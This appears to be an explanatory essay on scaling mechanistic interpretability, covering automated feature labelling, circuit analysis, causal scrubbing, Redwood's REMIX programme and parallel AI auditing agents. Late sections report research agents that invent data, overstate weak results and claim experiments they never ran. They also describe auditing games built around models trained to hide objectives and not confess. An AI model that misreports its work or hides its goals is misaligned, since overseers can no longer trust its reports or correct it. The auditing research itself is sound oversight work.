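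*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) gives EleutherAI's costs in more detail. Writing descriptions for a million features would cost $200, and scoring them would cost about thirty times as much even with the cheapest method. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score each description on 100 passages would cost roughly $5,900 by detection, $6,800 by fuzzing, and $187,000 by token-by-token simulation.

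Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and weren't obviously worse. When people rated how well 81 descriptions matched various passages, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. SAE features scored well above neurons in these experiments, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAE features, so it isn't settled which unit is better.

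Choi and colleagues at the research laboratory Transluce returned to neurons and spent more on each one, about $0.046, or $21,000 in total. They labelled the positive and negative activations of all 458,752 neurons in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For each sign, a small explainer model wrote 25 descriptions, and a simulator model trained for the purpose chose the best.

Drafts could differ widely in quality. Among five descriptions of one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while another, which listed word fragments containing "ab", such as "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. This approach divides the work into repeated independent attempts and uses an automatic score to choose among the answers.

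On average, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 and those of human experts 0.55. The comparison slightly favours the machine, because its descriptions had been selected using this kind of score. Still, the human advantage that Bills and colleagues had found was gone within about a year and a half.

### Agents that revise their labels

A label written in a single attempt depends on what the explainer notices. InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, treats its first label as a hypothesis. It writes 12 passages that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the label where its predictions were poor. The experiments allowed up to four revisions.

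The first label for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 was about knowledge and understanding of technology. It covered the subject of the passages but left out their language, and the revised label was about informal French in discussions of technology. The feature was no more active on passages for the first label than on the controls, but for the best revised label the difference was 2.5 standard deviations.

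InterpAgent ranks the competing labels on seven metrics and averages the ranks:

- Detection, on five passages that activate the feature and five that don't.
- Fuzzing, on up to five activating passages with one or two random words marked.
- Surprisal, which here means how much better the activating passages fit the label than the controls do, in a language model's opinion.
- Embedding similarity, a numerical measure of whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating passages than to the controls.
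- The p-value from a test of whether the feature is more active on the activating passages.
- Cohen's *d*, the size of that difference in standard deviations.
- A mark out of ten from a language model that compares the label with the strongest examples.

Four of the seven checks are judgements by a language model, and two more use the same activity measurements, so the seven are not independent. The first two are based on very few passages.

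A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the last figure covers only 60 features. But each comparison included up to four revised labels and only one original. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time.

So these win rates don't show that revision improves a label. The French example shows that it can, but a fair test would compare the revisions with four more unrevised labels. The extra drafts may help either way, since Choi and colleagues got better labels just by choosing among many.

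With GPT-4o mini, the loop used about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with about 700 for a single attempt. Each feature cost 0.6 cents and took nearly three minutes. Extra workers can't shorten that time because the revisions to a label have to happen in order, but they can label different features in parallel.

The other half of InterpAgent searches for features worth explaining. A user asks for features related to a topic, such as Romance languages, and the program tests whether each feature is more active on prompts in those languages than on other prompts. It found 2,453 candidates, and a language model screened them and kept 18.

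The search also works on neurons. In a small model that was trained on Python code and had most of its weights set to zero, it found two of the four neurons for closing quotation marks that researchers had found by hand. The program took under two minutes, compared with about a day for the researchers. A search like this can find only differences that somebody put into the prompts. It missed one of the other neurons because that neuron fires for both single and double quotes and so didn't distinguish the groups of prompts.

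In other systems, several agents work together on one unit. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of agents to split a polysemantic neuron's description into separate meanings and revise them. The revised description predicts the neuron's activity better than one written in a single pass.

### What it would cost to label Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B, the model in Cammarata's audits, has 64 layers according to DEV.co's *Qwen3-32B*, and 25,600 neurons per layer according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Multiplying these figures gives 1,638,400 neurons, or 3,276,800 poles at two per neuron.

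If describing each pole takes 3,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $2, describing the whole model would take 9.8 billion tokens and cost about $20,000. If people did the same job, spending one hour on each pole and working 1,800 hours a year, it would take about 1,800 person-years, or 36 years for Shlegeris's 50 interns.

The total cost is sensitive to the assumed number of tokens. Going by EleutherAI's measurements, 3,000 tokens are enough for one description and a test on roughly a dozen passages. Fuzzing on 100 passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' estimate, would raise the total to about $137,000. Using as many tokens per pole as InterpAgent does would make it about $110,000. All of these totals are small compared with the cost of employing people for the same task, and a person who spent an hour on a label wouldn't necessarily write a better one. Paulo and colleagues found that a person's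 descriptions scored about as well as those of Llama and Claude.

### What a complete set of labels leaves out

A label usually describes only a unit's strongest activity. Neuronpedia labels one feature of GPT-2 small "references to cleanliness and tidiness" and lists it as active on 0.875% of tokens. That would be about 27,500 tokens in the sample of 3.1 million behind that page, and an explainer normally receives a few dozen of them at most.

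Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer saw a unit's strongest examples, its labels were concise and specific but failed on weaker examples. Showing it examples from the whole range produced labels that covered more cases, but some were too vague to be useful. Choi and colleagues used only the strongest examples, though they acknowledge that the behaviour researchers want to explain sometimes depends on weaker activity.

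Short passages cause a similar problem. Paulo and colleagues showed their explainer 32 tokens at a time, so a feature that responds to something several paragraphs earlier would probably get a bad label. They left such features for later work.

More seriously, the label omits what the unit does to the rest of the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate in both cases.

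Some units are easy to describe only by their effect. EleutherAI found a feature in another small model, Pythia, that fires on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks. Its explainer could find no pattern until it was given the words the feature made more likely, such as "her", "she" and "herself". The feature promotes female pronouns, but a label based on the preceding text would have to describe all the situations in which such a pronoun might come next.

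Paulo and colleagues therefore added a test that intervenes on the feature by strengthening it while the model writes, then measures whether the resulting text makes the label easier for another model to guess. Features that scored badly on fuzzing had a weak tendency to score better on this test. A project could run it on every unit in parallel, like the rest of the pipeline. InterpAgent can also intervene on features, but by default the result doesn't affect how it ranks the labels.

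A sweep of a chat model with 442,368 neurons shows that such interventions are practical for every neuron. Researchers raised and then lowered each neuron's activity, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Every neuron got the same test, so the results are easy to compare. But a single question reveals only the effects that appear in its answer, so a neuron for closing quotation marks in Python might well seem to do nothing.

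Pushing neurons one at a time also can't show what they do in combination. Two neurons may matter only when both are active, or one may compensate when the other is removed. Qwen3-32B has about 5.4 trillion pairs of poles, and examining them all at the first estimate's price of 0.6 cents each would cost $32 billion. Most of those pairs presumably never matter. An organiser could make the list far shorter by keeping only the units that are active during a particular behaviour, but someone would first have to choose the behaviour.

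## Assigning behaviours to people and teams

A team that takes on a behaviour can't know in advance how large the assignment is, because the circuit may involve any of the model's components. The team has to decide how to score the model's answers before running any experiments.

### What one assignment contains

The best-known example is *indirect object identification*, the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced most of GPT-2 small's ability to do this to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which it sorted into seven classes.

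They generated sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on the same task, probably because it compares the right name with every possible next word, not just the other name. Two teams could easily think they were studying the same behaviour while scoring it differently.

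To find the heads, Wang and colleagues developed *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes a head's activity only along the direct route from that head to a chosen destination. The substitute activity came from a version of the sentence with three unrelated names. They started at the output and worked backwards:

1. Three late heads had a large direct effect on the answer. These *name mover heads* attend mostly to "Mary", meaning that they give that token a large weight, and copy whatever they attend to. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its top five outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.
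2. Something had to make the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching the routes into them led to four *S-inhibition heads* (S is for subject). With those heads patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John".
3. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so their information about the first one had to come from elsewhere. It came from *duplicate token heads*, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and from induction heads, which attend to the token just after the first.
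4. The induction heads depend in turn on previous token heads, as they do in the "Mr D urs ley" example.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which take over if the regular ones are removed.

Unexpectedly, the induction heads here mostly help to mark where the first "John" is, instead of predicting the word that followed it. When the researchers altered the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads, the score fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position made little difference. Someone who was assigned a single induction head and relied on the textbook description could have missed this.

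A larger team could have studied the four S-inhibition heads in parallel, but finding them this way required finding the name movers first.

The finished circuit did well on some tests and badly on others. With every other head replaced by its average activity, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a circuit with about half as many heads kept 97%, so a less complete circuit can score higher on this measure of faithfulness. To test completeness, the researchers compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a deliberate search for bad cases found gaps as large as 3.09, almost as much as the full model's original logit difference.

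Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so a sentence that repeats both names should confuse the model. When "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. Still, outsiders can appreciate a correct prediction about new sentences more easily than a diagram of 26 heads.

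The five researchers left much unexplained. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first one, but they left the role of those layers for later work. They also skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. To their knowledge, this was the most detailed attempt of its kind on a language model, so an organiser should expect most assignments to produce less complete explanations.

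### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research had no common standard for judging explanations, and Lawrence Chan and colleagues designed *causal scrubbing* partly to supply one. According to Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), judging a result had required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour, and then a judgement call. The researchers wanted a program to derive the tests from the explanation itself.

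A researcher first writes the explanation in a fixed form: a diagram of the model's actual computations, a simpler diagram of what they are supposed to mean, and a matching between the two. Leaving a component unmatched means claiming that it doesn't matter for the behaviour.

In a simplified version of their example, a model receives three numbers and should answer yes if the first or the second is above 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C is irrelevant. To test this on the input (8, 0, 4), the program does the following:

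1. It starts at the output and works backwards. When it needs the activity of a matched component, it randomly picks another input that should give the same result there. For A, it could pick (5, 6, 7), because 5 is also above 3.
2. It applies the same procedure to everything that feeds into A. Since A supposedly depends only on the first number, the second and third can come from any other input.
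3. For C, it uses the activity from a random input.
4. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the scrambled model's average performance with the original's.

Suppose A really checks whether the first number is above 6. The original model answers yes to (8, 0, 4), but it answers no when A's activity is taken from (5, 6, 7). The score falls, and the researcher learns that the explanation is wrong without anyone else examining it.

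If $L$ is the loss, the score is the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

For a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 100% means the scrambling did not raise the loss.

The method helped improve an explanation of induction in a two-layer model. The simple two-head explanation recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers then allowed the induction head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some other routes for information, which raised the score to 86%. A participant in a large project could make this sort of improvement alone, checking the score after each change.

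Comparing two people's scores is harder because more detailed explanations allow more replacements and so have more opportunities to fail. On the bracket model, explanations that covered only some of the heads' inputs recovered 84% and 88%, while the one that combined all the claims recovered 72%. At the extreme, an explanation on which everything matters allows no replacements and gets a perfect score. Ranking teams by score alone would therefore reward less detailed explanations.

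A good score also can't prove that an explanation is right. If two properties always occur together in the examples, the test can't show which one a component responds to. Leaving out parts that work against the behaviour, such as negative name movers, can make an explanation look more complete than it is. In the worst case, the test's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

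### The REMIX experiment

Redwood thought this was enough to try parallel research on a larger scale. The Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX) ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23. Redwood planned to bring 30 to 50 participants to Berkeley and pay for their time, housing and travel. Applicants needed Python and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability.

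The organisers wanted explanations of many more behaviours, partly to test whether their findings from the Mary and John task applied to other tasks and models. They also wanted to find people to hire and to practise running a large collaborative project, which they thought might be useful to AI safety at some point. Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably be worth the money, but he saw strong reasons for doubt and said the decision depended partly on the value of the training and experience.

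The first week was for training. Participants were to learn Redwood's software on Monday, reproduce the induction results on Tuesday, then try causal scrubbing and work on the bracket model, and reproduce some of the indirect-object results on Friday. After that, small groups would investigate behaviours, mostly in one model, probably GPT-2 small, and read and criticise each other's findings. By default, Redwood's staff directed the research, so participants didn't have to arrive with a plan. They could explore with whatever methods they liked, but had to run causal scrubbing on any serious result before submitting it for internal review.

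A known weakness of Redwood's method was that Redwood had built it on behaviours picked because they looked easy to explain. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches for lost keys only where the light is good. He suspected that language models mostly rely on a huge number of correlations and rules of thumb. When Redwood studied how a model chooses between "is" and "was", it found many small effects instead of a neat circuit.

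If he is right, fifty successful teams might explain fifty easy behaviours and leave most of the model unexplained. Shlegeris and his Redwood colleague Greenblatt later gave a more general reason for pessimism in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Biologists can study a protein largely on its own because its parts interact far more with each other than with the rest of the cell. Shlegeris and Greenblatt doubt that a transformer's activity forms similar clusters. If it doesn't, no list of behaviours would divide the model cleanly.

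REMIX's results are hard to judge. Redwood Research's page on the programme gives its aims and dates but no results, and no public list of findings or full assessment is easy to find. Some of its teaching material is available with the open-source software for causal scrubbing. One participant wrote enthusiastically about how good life had been that month, but this is little evidence of the quality of the research. Outside critics, drawing on private conversations, complained that many projects had too little mentorship and failed in predictable ways.

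The organisers were losing faith in the work while it was going on. Greenblatt recalls that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began, and Shlegeris remembers wondering during a week's break in December whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. Part of the reason was causal scrubbing, which from about November had been showing that explanations they had trusted were substantially incomplete. Their results on the Mary and John circuit were, in Shlegeris's word, mediocre.

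Redwood gave up interpretability a few months later. In a comment on the causal scrubbing post, Shlegeris wrote that he wished they had never tried to produce faithful explanations, though he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one. He had also admitted that he didn't know what a score of 20% or 50% meant. An explanation with such a score might be mostly right but missing some small factors, or it might be useless. Another commenter was more positive, saying researchers had used the method with some success on very small models, where an explanation of modular arithmetic held up quite well.

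REMIX is weak evidence about whether a large group can divide the work by behaviour, because most participants had only a few weeks after their training and its leaders were changing their minds about the whole field. It is better evidence about the bottlenecks that Shlegeris had listed for his 50 interns. By the winter, Redwood had the tools, an organisation and at least a partial test of quality. But its own experienced researchers still had trouble producing explanations that did well on the test, and hiring more beginners wouldn't have solved that.

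### When two teams study the same heads

Even easy behaviours may not be separate. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the Mary and John task with one about coloured objects. A prompt for the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the colour task.

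Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads for each task, which gave 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both circuits. The name circuit also had three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, while the colour circuit had three *content gatherer heads*, which bring information about the question to the end of the prompt. If a separate team studied each task, 25 of the 28 heads in the colour circuit would also be on the name team's list.

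In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word, either "John" or "pencil", and late heads copy one of the options. The repetition steers the late heads away from the repeated word in the name task, but towards the right object in the colour task.

Suppose two teams had done this separately. One might say that a late head "copies the name of the person receiving something", and the other might say that it "copies the colour of the object in the question". Each description would pass tests on its own team's sentences. But a more accurate description is that the head copies whichever option it attends to, and neither team would have much reason to suspect this from its own task.

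A team that studied only the colour task would probably dismiss the inhibition heads as noise. They are active in that task but spread their effect over all the colours, including the right one, so patching them slightly improves the model's performance. Merullo and colleagues knew what these heads do with names, so they adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, which raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit, which is good evidence that the shared description is correct.

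An organiser can't assume this much overlap elsewhere. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit GPT-2 small uses to judge whether one number is greater than another shares essentially no heads or steps with its circuit for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. It also describes a comparison of two tasks that both end in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads they share might only be handling the answer. Two teams studying different tasks could face the same problem if the answers have the same form.

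Since software can find the important heads, running it on all the behaviours before assigning any explanations would make sense. One person could then take each head that appears in several circuits and test a single description of it on all those tasks. In Merullo and colleagues' example, the colour team would have only three heads of its own to explain. This would save the team a lot of work, but its account would depend heavily on correct descriptions of the other 25.

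### Smaller assignments and open lists

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* (2025) reduce the assignment from a behaviour to a single prompt. Software draws a graph of how the model's features influenced other features and the answer on that prompt. A person then reads the graph, groups related features and tests the resulting account by intervening on the model. A project can easily give a hundred people a prompt each. However, the account of one prompt may not apply to the next, whereas Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on thousands of sentences. Someone still has to compare the hundred accounts and work out which describe the same mechanism.

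Lists of open problems are a looser way to share out behaviours. Neel Nanda published a list of 200 in 2022. Anyone can choose a problem from such a list without applying to a programme or moving to Berkeley, and the organiser has little to do. This suits a field that has grown in about five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds, according to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

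The disadvantage is that nobody is in charge. Two people may solve the same problem without knowing it, nobody may choose the dull problems, and there is no internal review like the one at REMIX. A list also reflects what its author thought was important when writing it. The later review by Sharkey and colleagues has many authors, so it depends less on one person's taste.

80,000 Hours reports that Nanda still considers mechanistic interpretability very useful, but potentially in quite a different way from how he first expected. He also thinks people risk relying on it too much, as if it could solve the whole problem of making AI safe, according to the same report. Greenblatt describes his current approach as picking good projects and giving them to the research fellows he mentors, which involves more supervision than a public list does.

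Shlegeris would now choose assignments by their practical results. He thinks researchers who use a model's internals should measure whether doing so helps with some further task, and he and Greenblatt came to insist on comparing every method with the best simple alternative. Greenblatt gives the example of *auditing games*, in which researchers try to find a problem that someone has deliberately put into a model. In the work he had seen, researchers only needed to notice a few individual active features, not explain a circuit in detail. The organiser of such a game knows the right answer, so they can give it to many teams at once and see which of them find the problem.

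## Running AI agents in parallel

An organiser can give an auditing game to AI agents as easily as to people, and can run as many copies of an agent as the budget allows. Each agent can investigate the whole question before the findings are pooled, or explain one component of the model before the explanations are combined. Researchers have tried both designs, mostly on small circuits or on models with a planted answer.

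### One agent per component

The agent that Khan and colleagues built is called HyVE, for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain". For each component of a located circuit, it does the following:

1. It plans what to look at, runs Python code to inspect the component's activity, and summarises the result.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
3. It plans an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and states which result would count against the proposal. Then it runs the experiment and decides.
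4. If the proposal fails, it returns to step 2 and tries again, up to three times in all. If none of the three succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

After going through every component, HyVE labels each with one of five general roles and describes what the whole circuit does.

One test model outputs, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the sequence "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and a head in the next layer averages the marks. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x", and planned to test this by swapping the MLP's activity between "x" tokens and other tokens. If the proposal is right, the output should change as if the tokens had been swapped.

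HyVE explains components one at a time, but its loop for each one doesn't use the explanations of the others, so an organiser could run it on all of them at once. The drawback is that the agents couldn't use each other's findings. In the Mary and John circuit, researchers understood the S-inhibition heads by first understanding the name movers that they feed. An agent that sees only an S-inhibition head would have to guess what its output is for, and the merging step would have to correct any wrong guess.

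Khan and colleagues scored the explanations on circuits with known answers. These came from 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs for tasks like counting and sorting, then retrained to make the weights look more natural. Khan and colleagues labelled the 163 components by hand. They left out two versions of the Mary and John task because its circuit is too well known.

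| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0–1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components have the tag "mapper" and an agent that always gave that answer would score 44%. The written descriptions are a harder test, and even the best models got little more than half the available marks on them.

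The three strongest models almost always proposed explanations that fit their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. One agent proposed that an MLP detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens, then planned only to check whether disabling parts of the MLP hurt performance. A drop in performance would fit many other explanations equally well. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, whereas Claude's code nearly always ran. Having GPT-5.4 plan the tests and Claude write the code would be worth trying, and would also divide the work on each component by stage.

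Without testing, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 75% to 65% for Claude and from 83% to 69% for Gemini. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It described the tasks correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading that model. A correct description of what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found how the circuit works.

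For the same reason, the 83% is weak evidence of how well the merging step works. The circuits have fewer than two components on average, so there was usually little to merge. Errors would build up in larger circuits. With 79% of the tags correct, a 26-head circuit like the one for Mary and John would have five or six wrong tags, which a person or another agent would have to find. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 26 right would be about 0.2%.

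Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model. The circuit has ten components, including backups and some that look important but have little effect. Claude explained eight correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best task descriptions on the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. Its explanations often credited a component with producing the correct answer just because the component's activity pointed towards that answer. This is only one circuit, but an organiser who had chosen Gemini for its benchmark score would have received mostly wrong explanations.

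### Many agents on the whole question

HyVE can't start until someone has found the circuit. An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, but doesn't know what, has no list of components to hand out. Anthropic deliberately created this situation for four teams of human researchers. It used reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training and can reward some behaviours by mistake. Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed these programs would score highly, including the behaviours they reward by mistake. The model had learned 52 of these behaviours, and the teams had to find the objective behind them.

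People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start fresh as often as the organisers like. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that can chat with the model it is auditing, search that model's training data and use interpretability tools. In one investigation, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommends bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to it.

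A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

To judge whether that is a good return on the extra work, suppose that each investigation succeeds with probability $q$ and that $n$ of them run separately. The chance that at least one succeeds is

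$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.13$, this gives 43% for four investigations, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. So pooling did about as well as four separate attempts would if someone could always recognise the right answer among them.

With one agent and one target model, the 13% already accounts for the agent's blind spots, so the formula isn't too optimistic just because every copy shares them. Separate runs are like repeated tosses of the same biased coin. If Anthropic pooled more than four separate runs, at least one of them probably found the right answer more than 42% of the time, and the pooling sometimes lost it.

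If each of $n$ independent investigations has a chance $q$ of finding the right answer, and the merging step has a chance $s$ of picking that answer when at least one investigation has found it, the success rate is $s\,[1-(1-q)^n]$. With ten investigations, a rate of 42% would mean that $s$ is about 0.56, so the merging step would discard the right answer in nearly half of the cases where an investigation had found it. A simple vote could easily do this, because usually only one or two of the ten investigations would be right, and three that made the same mistake would outvote them. It makes more sense to test each answer with new experiments.

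Pooling can also do better than the formula predicts, because the formula counts each investigation as a complete success or a complete failure. An agent that finds only the bottled water counts as a failure, but if four other agents each find a different odd habit, merging their findings may reveal what the five habits have in common. Agents could also share such clues while they work, but then one agent's early mistake could mislead all of them.

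The 42% may not carry over to other models. Anthropic both developed and tested the agent on this game, and researchers had planted the problem. The agents also sometimes lost track of their own work in long investigations, in ways that people wouldn't.

Anthropic divided the work differently for another agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. This agent doesn't have to choose a single answer, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

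### When more attempts don't help

Most of the numbers above come from a single target. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test. It uses 56 models trained with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and trained not to confess when asked. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses each time, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

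Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The formula is too optimistic here. With $q = 0.37$ and $n = 16$, it gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success, but the 37% is an average over models, some of which are much harder than others. If the agent had a 74% chance on half of the models and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 37%, but the agent would never solve more than half of the models, however many attempts it made.

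The results partly fit this pattern. The agent reliably found behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery. On one model trained to oppose AI regulation, it failed in all sixteen attempts that used conversation alone. It succeeded 88% of the time with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. A seventeenth attempt without the oracle might have succeeded, but a better tool was clearly more useful than many extra copies of the agent.

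The most successful tools used another language model to generate a wide range of prompts, ran them all on the target model, and gave the agent the replies. They didn't look inside the target model. This approach raised the success rate above 50%. One target model gave glowing feedback only to researchers from Anthropic, so an agent could chat with it for a long time without noticing anything. One of the tools had this model write messages that a user might send, and some of them mentioned working at Anthropic. When the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with praise.

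Interpretability tools and searching the training data had been essential to winning Anthropic's earlier game, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that interpretability tools helped mainly on easier targets. In one model, SAE features pointed towards AI regulation, but the agent had to pick them out of a long list of irrelevant ones.

A good tool wasn't always enough. Agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, and sometimes saw the hidden behaviour but didn't recognise its importance. An organiser could reduce some of these problems by giving each agent a different tool and requiring it to use that tool thoroughly. Sixteen agents working this way should cover more than sixteen that all start with the same casual conversation.

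### Supervising the agents

The speaker in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* called interpretability a "dream problem" for agents, because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and an agent can test many of its claims by intervening on the model. But letting an agent choose its own experiments doesn't always improve the results. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, an agent for labelling SAE features only matched the scores of a fixed pipeline.

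Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) gives practical advice from several months of using agents for interpretability. It mainly recommends letting an agent work in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes and keeps the model loaded between steps. Without one, an agent may spend several minutes loading a model, hit a trivial error, and have to start again. Agents also left behind many nearly identical files, whereas a dated notebook gives the reviewer one record of each experiment. Notebooks might also help HyVE, since much of its code failed.

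Goodfire favours giving several agents the same open-ended question. In research, agents tend to try different approaches, and the effort is worthwhile if one of them finds something useful. In software development, by contrast, several agents working on the same feature waste effort and may break each other's code. A successful first experiment also tends to suggest several follow-ups, which agents can run at the same time. In one early trial, an agent asked to find interesting features in a model of DNA rediscovered one that researchers had already thought worth publishing. This result is encouraging, although the researchers knew what a good answer looked like.

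The difficulty is that agents report success too readily. Goodfire describes three forms of this:

- An agent that can't get the data it needs makes some up, or draws the graph it expected to see.
- It presents a poor result as a "meaningful signal", or reports the one input in a hundred that worked.
- It takes a bug for a breakthrough, for example by accepting a score of 100% without suspicion.

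*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that agents sometimes claim to have run an ablation when their code shows that they didn't. Running more agents makes these problems worse. If 5% of failed experiments are reported as successes, a hundred agents that each run one failed experiment will produce about five false discoveries. The step that merges the agents' findings needs their code and results as well as their final reports, because the reports alone aren't enough to tell false discoveries from real ones.

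Goodfire uses other agents as critics. Some review finished experiments, and others watch experiments as they run and step in when they see a shortcut. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Using a different company's model as the critic seems sensible because it is less likely to make the same mistake.

Goodfire found that human checking was the main bottleneck even with critics. If an agent finishes an experiment every hour and a person needs half an hour to check it, one person can keep up with two agents. Unchecked results do less harm in research than in software, because researchers can set unread experiments aside and work on related questions, whereas a company may come to depend on a program that none of its staff understand. An organiser can therefore run far more experiments than anyone will check, provided nobody builds on the unchecked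 ones.

Agents also lack much of what a human colleague would know, such as which ideas the team has already tried and why it dropped them. A hundred new agents might all repeat the same failed experiment unless someone writes this down.

### Reading the weights directly

All these agents learn about a model mainly by running it. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed that an agent may sometimes be able to read the model's weights instead. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out from a small network's weights alone that the network had been trained to play the video game Pong. Takehi and colleagues call the general ability to read and write weights *weight-space programming*.

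If it worked on large models, an organiser could hand out pieces of a model as text, and the workers wouldn't need to run anything.

Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, by changing 0.016% of them. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that the model hadn't learned any new mathematics. Before the repair, 93% of its answers ran into the length limit, often because it kept repeating its reasoning. Astra traced the problem to two layers, and after the repair only 33% of answers reached the limit. The same approach didn't significantly improve a small Gemma model, whose mistakes had no single local cause.

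Besides inspecting the weights, Astra could run Python and test its ideas on practice problems. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. The repair is therefore better evidence that an agent can do ordinary interpretability research than that it can understand a model just by reading its weights.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated some of the experiments in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each read the weights of four game-playing networks three times and named the right game every time. On shuffled weights, both did no better than chance, so their correct answers depended on how the weights were arranged.

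Most of it came from the first layer. Each weight there belongs to a known square of the game board and a known type of object, so a person can see much the same thing in a simple plot of the weights' sizes. In the ball game Breakout, for instance, the paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

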